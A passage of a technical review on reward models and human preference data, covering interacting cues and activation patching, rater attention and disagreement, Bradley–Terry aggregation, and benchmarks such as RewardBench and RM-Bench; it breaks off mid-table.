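If cues simply add up, clear pairs are enough, and their large margins are convenient and have no drawback. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives some support for assuming that cues add up. Its rule of thumb is that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. A reward model's margin is on a similar scale, because under Bradley–Terry it is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other. But the rule comes from work on ordinary language models, and the same guide advises researchers to test a range of prompts.

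### When the cues interact

Now give the first model an extra term of $1.5s$ that acts only when the cues disagree.

| A is better on | $2c + s$ | $c + 2s$ | $2c + s$, plus $1.5s$ if the cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness only | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Style only | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −3 | −3 | −3 |

On clear pairs, switching off style still lowers the margin from 3 to 2, and switching off correctness still lowers it to 1, because a cue of 0 doesn't oppose the other cue. From these results, the researcher would predict a margin of +1 for the correct but badly written answer. The actual margin is −0.5, so the reward model picks the wrong answer. The worry about clear pairs therefore depends on whether cues interact in real reward models, which is an empirical question.

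The researcher could not detect the interaction from scores alone, even with all four kinds of pair, because the additive formula $1.25c + 1.75s$ reproduces the whole last column. The evidence for the interaction is that ablations on clear pairs predict a margin of 1 for the conflict pair, but its actual margin is −0.5. This check requires conflict pairs, which exist in test sets such as RM-Bench, but it doesn't require patching on them.

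A reward model reads each answer separately, so it can't detect that one answer is more correct and the other better written. The extra term in the example therefore has to arise within a single answer. For instance, the model might score a wrong, plain answer 0; a correct, plain one 2; a wrong, polished one 2.5; and a correct, polished one 3. Polish then adds 1 point to a correct answer and 2.5 to a wrong one. The clear pair has a margin of 3 and the conflict pair −0.5, as in the table.

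Patching between the two answers of a clear pair can reveal that style and correctness interact. Pasting the plain style into the run on the correct, polished answer lowers the score from 3 to 2, as it would if the cues added up. Pasting the polished style into the run on the wrong, plain answer raises the score from 0 to 2.5, where addition would give 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the first effect always equals the second plus an interaction term, here 1 = 2.5 − 1.5. They recommend treating the interaction as a warning that a conclusion may depend on the prompt.

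They also show that the interaction is zero if the effects of the patched part and of everything that bypasses it simply add. Otherwise, the more the change of input alters both, the larger the interaction can be. They ranked attention heads in language models by patching in each direction and compared the rankings. When the two prompts differed in a single word, as in a test of singular and plural verbs, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and in larger versions of GPT-2 to as little as 0.10. The two answers in a clear preference pair usually differ in far more than one word, so patching between them can produce large interactions.

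Patching in both directions is still an imperfect substitute for a real conflict pair, because the layers before the patch process the original answer. If an early layer responds to the combination of a confident tone and a false statement, patching a later layer won't trigger that response.

Interactions between parts of a network are a related problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures them in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the three attention heads that mainly do this lowered the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, almost double the sum of the heads' separate effects (0.67). The effects of a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive, so the results fit the rule of thumb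 in most places but break it among the heads that matter most for the task. Sharkey and colleagues list backup behaviour among the unsolved problems in finding circuits.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) covers a more awkward case, in which an outcome has several causes and each is enough on its own. Removing them one at a time changes nothing, so a researcher may conclude that none of them matters. Clear pairs may be especially prone to this because the better answer is often more accurate, more complete and better organised at once. If the network's response levels off after one or two good signs, each of the others will look unimportant.

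### Information in votes and error in patches

Clear and close pairs also differ in how much a single observation reveals. If a judge prefers the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, one vote carries Fisher information of

$$I(m) = p(1-p)$$

about the margin. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. With $n$ votes, the standard error of the estimated margin is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

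At a margin of 0, each vote carries 0.25, and 100 votes give a standard error of 0.2. At a margin of 3, each vote carries about 0.045, and the standard error is 0.47. At a margin of 6 it is about 2. In that last case, 100 votes will be unanimous more than three quarters of the time, and a unanimous vote is nearly as compatible with a margin of 5 or 8. Anyone who wants to learn the size of people's preferences should therefore ask about close pairs. (To learn only which answer is better, a few votes on a clear pair are enough.)

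Patching, by contrast, works better on clear pairs, because the same error matters less when the margin is large. If the measured effect of a patch is off by 0.1, the error is half of a margin of 0.2 but less than 2% of a margin of 6. A network normally gives the same text the same score every time, so such errors come not from chance but partly from side effects, such as a difference in length that a patch carries over, and partly from rounding. Nadaf ran both reward models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which a score between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 0.0625. If the final scores are stored this way, rounding can shift a margin by up to that amount, which is trivial next to Skywork's average margin of 9.4 on safety pairs but almost a third of a margin of 0.2.

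This is a good reason not to trust patching on a single close pair, or to report effects there as a percentage of the margin. It is a weaker reason to leave close pairs out, because a researcher can record the change in points and average over many pairs. If each pair has an independent error of 0.1, the average over 400 pairs has an error of 0.005. Rounding errors probably average out like this, but side effects may not if the correct answers in a dataset also tend to be longer.

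### Close differences and hidden ones

The calculation for votes assumes that raters can see the difference between the answers. Xing drops this assumption. In the attention model, the log odds that a rater picks the first answer are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in worth that the rater would find after weighing all the relevant evidence. The multiplier $\beta$, which is never negative, represents attention. When it is 0, the difference has no effect on the vote. The default $\eta$ represents any tendency to pick one answer regardless of its worth, perhaps because it comes first or has tidier formatting. Xing takes the equation's form from economic theory about people for whom each unit of information has a cost. For such a rater, $\beta$ is 1 divided by that cost.

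The two camping lists, a pair that is "hard because close", might have $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$. The two scripts for deleting duplicate photographs, a pair that is "hard because hidden", might have $\Delta = 4$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With no default, $\ell = 0.2$ for both pairs, so in each case 55% of raters pick the better answer and the training target is a margin of 0.2.

Attention also affects how informative a vote is, so an evenly split vote is the most informative kind only when raters are paying attention. The Fisher information about $\Delta$ is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, so a vote on the scripts carries 1/400 of the information in a vote on the lists, even though the votes split the same way. Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better script with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 81 votes, even if the analyst already knows $\beta$ and the size of the difference.

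A large majority is a sign of a large $\beta\Delta$, not of a large $\Delta$, so selecting pairs with large majorities favours differences that are easy to notice. If fluency, length and format are what hurried raters notice, as Xing suggests, then clear pairs will contain disproportionately many of those differences and fewer of the errors that take work to find.

Uneven attention can also put the fitted scores in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true worths of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and raters compare each pair equally often. Xing mainly analyses very small log odds but notes that the result also holds at moderate ones.

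| Pair | True difference | Attention $\beta$ | Raters who pick the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right in every comparison. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A. B ranks first because of its lopsided win over C, the only comparison that raters found easy. No set of scores fits exactly, because the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would have to sum to zero, and they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

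Neither more votes nor a larger network would correct this. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate worth, attention and defaults. For any worths and levels of attention, setting $\eta = \ell - \beta\Delta$ for each pair reproduces the votes perfectly. If the analyst rules out defaults, any worths that agree with the majorities still fit the votes, given suitable levels of attention. The votes in the table fit true worths of 100, 1 and 0 as well as they fit 2, 1 and 0.

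These results hold for an assumed equation. Xing derives it exactly only for a rater who looks optimally at one fixed state of the evidence, and otherwise adopts it as a reasonable simplification. The reversal comes from numbers chosen to produce it. The proof that votes can't separate the quantities allows attention and defaults to vary freely from pair to pair. In practice, an analyst might know, for instance, that raters check arithmetic more reliably than legal claims, which would narrow the possibilities.

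Xing looked for loops in which the log odds don't sum to zero, using 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds came from such loops, against 2.5% expected from chance, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. No single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and it shrank when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and many prompts, which can create such loops even if every voter pays attention.

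Data other than votes, such as response times, could help to tell close pairs from hidden ones. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of bars, Xing found that a person's choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, while the time they took revealed a little. People averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. But judging an angle is very different from checking a script, and a rater who overlooks the flaw in a script may decide quickly.

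### Raters who differ

Even fully attentive raters may want different things, but Bradley–Terry training gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ in this way, the training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

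The reason is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set it out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, the loss is lowest when, for every answer $y$,

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with $r_y$, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The proof uses only the vote shares, regardless of what produced them, so it also accounts for Xing's reversal. A wins 60% of votes on average against the other two answers, and B wins 64%.

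A margin therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the data. Without C, the same votes would put A above B. Halpern and colleagues describe a practical case in which adding near-copies of one answer changes the scores of others. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The resulting rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. It would put A back on top, but it treats a 60% majority the same as an 88% majority.

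Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 10, the answer that mentions it benefits the average user by 1.2 units. A reward model trained on this pair alone would still score that answer 1.39 points lower than the other, the margin that corresponds to an 80–20 vote.

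Evenly split votes have the same limitation. Halpern and colleagues point out that when each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one divided between two strong, opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of views.

Disagreement can also shrink margins on pairs where most people agree. Suppose that a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting single score rates all three equally, which makes every margin zero, although a two-thirds majority corresponds to a margin of 0.69. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show that a network able to distinguish more answers loses less information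 but also meets more loops like this one. On data about jokes and types of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no score can match the votes, training settles on the one whose predicted vote shares are closest on average, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

So far each answer could have whatever score fitted best, but a real network has to score every answer with the same weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a trained model can therefore score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other, because the weights that suit most comparisons are wrong for that one. A crude example is a model that can measure only length. If longer answers usually win, it will favour the longer answer even in a pair where everybody prefers the shorter. A filter for large positive margins removes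 that pair, although judges find it clear.

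## Studies of how people disagree over preference pairs

In theory, evenly split votes push a pair's margin towards zero, but in practice reward models learn from limited data, often with one label per pair, and then score answers that no rater has seen. Researchers need each rater's vote to find out whether these models are less confident on contested pairs, and few public preference datasets include individual votes.

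With *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released each rater's judgments for two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. HelpSteer2's developers had left pairs with high disagreement out of their main release, so anyone who used that release was working with clearer pairs.

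Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to draw up a list of ten causes, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% respectively, and requests with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

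Factual mistakes and other errors contributed to 14% and 24% of the disagreements. Some of these may be hidden-difference pairs, in which one rater noticed the error and another didn't. But most disagreements came from taste or from different readings of the request, and many of those had low stakes.

### Confident scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, once with the majority's choice as the label and once with every rater's vote as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that the MultiPref models assigned to whichever answer they scored higher.

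| Test pairs | Number | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rater preferred the other answer | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Raters disagreed | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Some raters strongly preferred each answer | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A probability of 79.8%, or a margin of about 1.4, is plausible for some diverging pairs, since a 3–1 vote counts as diverging and corresponds to 75%. It is more telling that neither model was noticeably more confident when raters agreed. Both were less confident on ties, so their confidence partly reflected how close a pair was, but not whether raters disagreed about it.

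Training on every vote corrected the model's average confidence, but its margins didn't indicate which pairs divided people. The model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a 76.2% chance of being preferred, on average, but raters preferred that answer only 66.3% of the time. For the model trained on every vote, the figures were 64.7% and 64.8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify the pairs that people strongly disagree about. A score of 0.5 means that the margin does no better than chance, and 1 means that it identifies the divided pairs perfectly. The four Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models, from Skywork and Nvidia, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref, so Nvidia's tended to have larger margins on the divided pairs than on the others. Models that they trained to predict the spread of opinion as well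 as the average scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The text of the answers therefore contains some weak clues about which pairs will divide people.

In later work, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also found smaller margins in models trained on vote shares than in models trained on majority labels. A reward model's confidence therefore depends partly on how its developers merged the votes. But this comparison covers margins overall, so it doesn't replicate the finding that margins fail to separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

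In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to look at 150 pairs and estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. These estimates are guesses about other people's preferences rather than counts of actual votes. A public reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, and 0.57 when it had several. Part of the gap arose because more of the second group came from datasets that the model hadn't been trained on. On datasets it had been trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69.

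### What a handful of votes can tell

Zhang and colleagues had to sort pairs into agreed and divided using three to five votes each. If a share $p$ of all raters would choose the first answer, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen raters all agree is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

| Division among all raters | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25% | 12.5% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 70–30 | 37% | 25% | 17% | 3% |
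| 90–10 | 73% | 66% | 59% | 35% |

Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset divide people evenly and half divide them 90–10. If a researcher collects three votes per pair and keeps the unanimous ones as the "clear" set, about a quarter of that set will be evenly divided pairs. With five votes, this falls to about 10%, but the researcher now throws out 41% of the 90–10 pairs. The "contested" set, which contains the pairs without a unanimous vote, is also mixed. With three votes, about 26% of it consists of 90–10 pairs where one voter happened to disagree.

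The 39% figure for MultiPref therefore doesn't imply that anything like 39% of pairs divide people evenly. If people split 90–10 on every pair, 34% of pairs would still show at least one dissent among four votes, though ties and the rule about slight preferences complicate the comparison. Sorting errors also make the two groups look more alike than they are, which may partly explain why margins fail to separate them, but these errors can't easily explain scores below 0.5.

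The four votes on each MultiPref pair come from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but the two groups still chose opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs.

Jha treats the choice of annotators as a decision that can change the labels. It may, but chance could also produce the 9.2%. If experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes, with 82% of each preferring the same response in every pair, the two groups of raters would still name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Distinguishing these explanations would require more raters of each kind on the same pairs.

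Small samples also make it hard to separate contested pairs from close ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed more when researchers limited the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality, so much of the disagreement there seems to have been about near-ties. Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref, where the experts' majority label differed from the crowd's about half the time whether the two language models were similar or very different in quality. But the models' overall quality is only a rough guide to any particular pair of answers, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better one.

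Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer gives some extra information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, in which researchers withheld one rater's vote and tried to predict it from the others. Even when all the others agreed, their votes were 3.65 percentage points more reliable as a predictor if their preference was strong than if it was weak. The gain is small, but developers often already collect this information and then discard it.

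### Disagreement as noise

Researchers usually take a majority vote because they assume that one answer is better and that dissenting votes are mistakes. If so, pairs with split votes should still be useful in training, because the mistakes will average out over many pairs.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots built to be engaging, trained reward models on pairs from user traffic with three raters each. It compared training on the unanimous pairs alone, on every vote, and on one randomly chosen vote per pair. It concluded that the data with less agreement could train a reward model effectively, but cautioned that factual tasks might need stricter agreement. The result fits the view that disagreement is noise, but it doesn't rule out real differences in taste. A model trained on data in which 60% of people prefer playful answers and 40% prefer sober ones will also learn what the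 majority likes.

A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. Someone who picked one side with 80% probability, independently each time, would be about this consistent. Since the "slightly better" choices were the unreliable ones, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one side "much better". This is a sensible way to get trustworthy labels, but it means that this evaluation, too, leaves out the hard pairs.

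Rating scales create a different kind of noise. *PEBS* (2026) points out that raters use a 0–100 scale differently, so a reward model trained on pooled scores may not fit any individual rater well. Direct comparisons avoid some of this noise, because a rater who gives every answer an extra point still prefers the same one.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements they studied are not noise, because raters had understandable reasons for choosing different answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, go further and argue that several answers can be valid at once. For example, someone who asks when Malaysia became independent could be told 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

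To test this, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether each answer was acceptable, instead of making them choose between answers. There were 107 prompts with three answers each, and three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show whether the answers reflected several valid perspectives or the participants were generally lenient. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since Chua and colleagues found that some of the answers a majority vote would discard reflected coherent local or practical viewpoints.

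*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from a setting with much more at stake. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most on responses about suicide and self-harm, and least on those about ADHD.

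Despite the low figures, the psychiatrists might have chosen the same answers in a direct comparison. One rater was often harsher than another, by up to 1.69 points out of 5, but a harsh rater and a lenient one can still rank two answers the same way. In interviews, however, the psychiatrists described different approaches to care. One put immediate safety first, another emphasized keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context. These approaches could easily lead to opposite choices between an answer that immediately directs someone to a crisis line and one that first asks about their situation. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each approach is, but it does show that experts can disagree even when the stakes are high.

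### Disagreement as discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters with judges, who apply general principles to particular cases. If someone feels ill, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. A rater choosing between them must decide which principle matters more. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to make that decision discretion.

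Their test requires a list of principles. They took 21 from an earlier project that had asked the public how chatbots should behave, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each principle. The results fall into three groups:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other
- conflict, where principles favour different answers
- indifference, where no principle favours either

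Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of the pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data and in PKU-SafeRLHF. On these pairs, the HH raters tended to side with principles such as rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism, and against being helpful or obedient, but no principle won every time. Two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on the HH data learned priorities fairly similar to the raters', ordering 14% and 21% of the possible pairs of principles differently.

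When the principles agreed, raters shouldn't have needed discretion, yet the human label went against the principles on 28.9% of the HH pairs and 14.4% of the PKU pairs. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some of these conflicts may come from mistakes by GPT-4o or from raters caring about something that wasn't on the list. The reward models trained on the HH labels went against the principles less often than the labels did, on about 22% of pairs. We would expect this if some of the human choices were random errors that training averaged out, so the study also offers some support for the noise reading. Both datasets have one overall label per pair, so the study can't measure how often two people would use their discretion differently.

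### No settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that every vote expresses a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had never thought about, and gave different ones when asked again. In their view, a rater may have no preference, construct one on the spot from whatever seems relevant, misunderstand the task, or have a genuine and fairly stable preference. Only the last case gives developers a strong reason to represent different points of view.

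Researchers have proposed checking whether people give similar ratings when they see the same item again, when the wording or order changes, and when several items concern the same value. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from many countries, one person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three sets of equivalent prompts, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

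Inattention could explain some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, because the more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings. The more consistent raters aren't necessarily better, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

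They also relied on judgement to sort inconsistencies into types. They took 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given the same exchange clearly different ratings, and classed 57% as showing no preference and 32% as showing a constructed preference. The two types differed mainly in whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

These readings can all be right about different pairs. A study that asked many people about the same pairs, and asked each person twice, could separate some of the causes. If people changed their own answers as often as they disagreed with one another, there would be little reason to attribute the disagreement to differences in values. Noise would be a poor explanation if people mostly repeated their own answers but still disagreed with one another. PRISM has repeated ratings, but according to Jha, no two people rated the same item. MultiPref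 has several raters per pair but wasn't designed to test whether they would change their minds.

### Interpretable models of individual raters

Another approach is to work out the rule each rater seems to follow. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) built annotator policy models, simple models that each predict whether a particular rater will call a response safe or unsafe. Other AI models first mark which of several hundred concepts, such as ammunition, occur in the text. The policy model then either adds up weights for those concepts or applies rules such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". It treats a text as safe unless some combination of concepts counts against it.

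Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. The policy models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the raters' labels. On one of the two datasets, however, the rule-based version flagged only about half to three fifths of the responses the raters had called unsafe. In a controlled test, they instructed one rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the policy models recovered the difference. They also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts a policy model relied on. In most cases, the rater's verdict on the edited text matched the policy model's prediction. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the rules describe what the rater responds to.

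They then applied the method to DICES, in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. With that many votes, the margin of error on an evenly split conversation is about nine percentage points, so a real split is easy to tell from chance. The researchers compared each person's rules with rules fitted to labels from safety experts.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. They had apparently misunderstood the instructions, which asked only about the chatbot's response. If many raters share this error, collecting more votes won't average it out. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to unclear guidelines. They also found differences between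 demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe.

The method describes disagreements much more specifically than a vote count does, but it has limits. With only 350 conversations and many possible rules, some rules may fit chance patterns in the data. Language models rated the edited conversations used to test the rules, and a similar check on people would require asking them to rate those conversations. DICES raters also judged whether one response was safe, not which of two was better. Researchers could adapt the method to preference pairs by using the differences between the two answers as concepts.

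### From divided votes to the reward model's computation

Votes can identify contested pairs, and the reasons people give, repeat ratings and policy models can help explain the disagreement. None of these shows how a reward model arrives at a margin of 1.4 on a contested pair, because different weights on the same cues can produce the same margin.

A policy model fitted to the reward model's own choices wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would still describe only which answers the network favours. Researchers could also use the public votes to train a small classifier that predicts disagreement among raters from an ordinary reward model's internal activity. If the classifier predicted disagreement where the margin fails to, the network would contain information about which pairs are contested that its final score doesn't reflect. Researchers would then need interventions to find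 out whether the network uses that information.

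## How reward models score and learn from hard pairs

Benchmarks for reward models mostly leave out contested pairs because the people who build them need labels they can defend. These benchmarks can still show whether accuracy falls when an error is harder to find or when the wrong answer has the more appealing style.

### RewardBench and its ceiling

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, a test of 2,985 pairs, because accuracy on existing tests could not rise much above 60–70%. Those tests used held-out pairs from preference datasets such as HH, and raters often disagreed about which answer was better. In each RewardBench pair, one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug in the other answer's code, so a good reward model should get every pair right.

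Many of the pairs turned out to be easy. One group pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker early model, and another pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. The Chat Hard section includes pairs with closer ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6) and pairs in which the wrong answer looks polished but responds to a different request. ArmoRM, the best open model in 2024, was right on 96.9% of the ordinary Chat pairs and 76.8% of the Chat Hard pairs.

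Two years later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, described RewardBench as close to saturated. In their comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B came first with 95.1% overall and 91.0% on Chat Hard. They also pointed out that in the mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often puts its final result in a box while the rejected answer uses a different format, so a model can rank those pairs correctly without checking any mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top models' RewardBench scores and the results of training with those models.

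### One right answer in four

Malik et al. made RewardBench 2 harder by mixing one right answer with three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real requests that had not appeared in other tests. In the factuality section, two language models separately judged whether each answer was accurate, and their judgments had to agree. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked whether each answer complied. In the section on focus, a language model slightly altered the request, and the wrong answers respond to the altered version.

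Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because the format changed. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 92.5% of RewardBench pairs and 73.1% of RewardBench 2 prompts, where it had to score the right answer above three wrong ones. If its errors were independent, a model that wins 92.5% of its comparisons would beat all three wrong answers only 79% of the time. Its errors probably aren't independent, because a low score for the right answer hurts it in all three comparisons, so the format explains less of the drop than this calculation implies. Still, the gap between the two percentages overstates how much harder the new pairs are.

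The best model at publication scored 84.1% overall, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Yue, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026) later reported 86.8% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, as the judge. They left out one section and tested on a subset of the rest, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

### RM-Bench and the same answers in three styles

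RM-Bench is more useful for studying clear and hard pairs because it varies the style of the answers while keeping the question and the error the same. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives a three-by-three grid of pairs for each prompt.

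Suppose someone asks how many moons Mars has. In an easy pair, a detailed, well-formatted answer gives the correct number, two, and a bare one-line answer gives three. In a hard pair, the bare answer is correct and the detailed one is wrong. In a normal pair, both answers have the same style. Each prompt provides three pairs of each kind. The hard pairs are conflict pairs, and the easy ones resemble the clear pairs in the two-cue example, where correctness and style favour the same answer.

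In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 36 reward models with seven or eight billion parameters. They had trained the models on HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3, datasets in which raters say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. One model, based on Llama and trained with the margin term from Llama 2, was right on 90.8% of easy pairs, 70.1% of normal pairs and 36.3% of hard pairs.

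Each easy pair has a matching hard pair with the two styles swapped. If a model is right on 90.8% of the easy pairs and 36.3% of the hard ones, then style outweighs correctness in at least 54.5% of the matched cases, meaning the model prefers the more elaborate answer both when that answer is right and when it is wrong.

A reward model that scored hard pairs at random would get about half of them right, but 34 of the 36 models got fewer than half right, so noise cannot explain this result. Training on different data or with a different loss function rarely changed the direction of the error. At least on this kind of hard pair, reward models fail in a consistent way that researchers could look for inside the network.

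Afsharrad and colleagues tested a new way to learn from the strength of preferences. Their network learns cut-off points that divide the range of possible margins into intervals, one for "slightly better", the next for "better", and so on, so nobody has to choose in advance how much a "significantly better" label should count. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the most successful version raised accuracy on hard pairs from 36.3% to 48.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 90.8% to 79.8% and on normal pairs from 70.1% to 66.8%. This looks more like the result of giving style less weight than of judging correctness better. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since a Mistral model gained nine points on hard pairs without losing any on easy ones.

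Other models have a much smaller gap, and in some the gap is reversed. The first row below comes from Afsharrad and colleagues, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues' comparison.

| Model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama 2 margin term | Scoring head | 90.8% | 70.1% | 36.3% |
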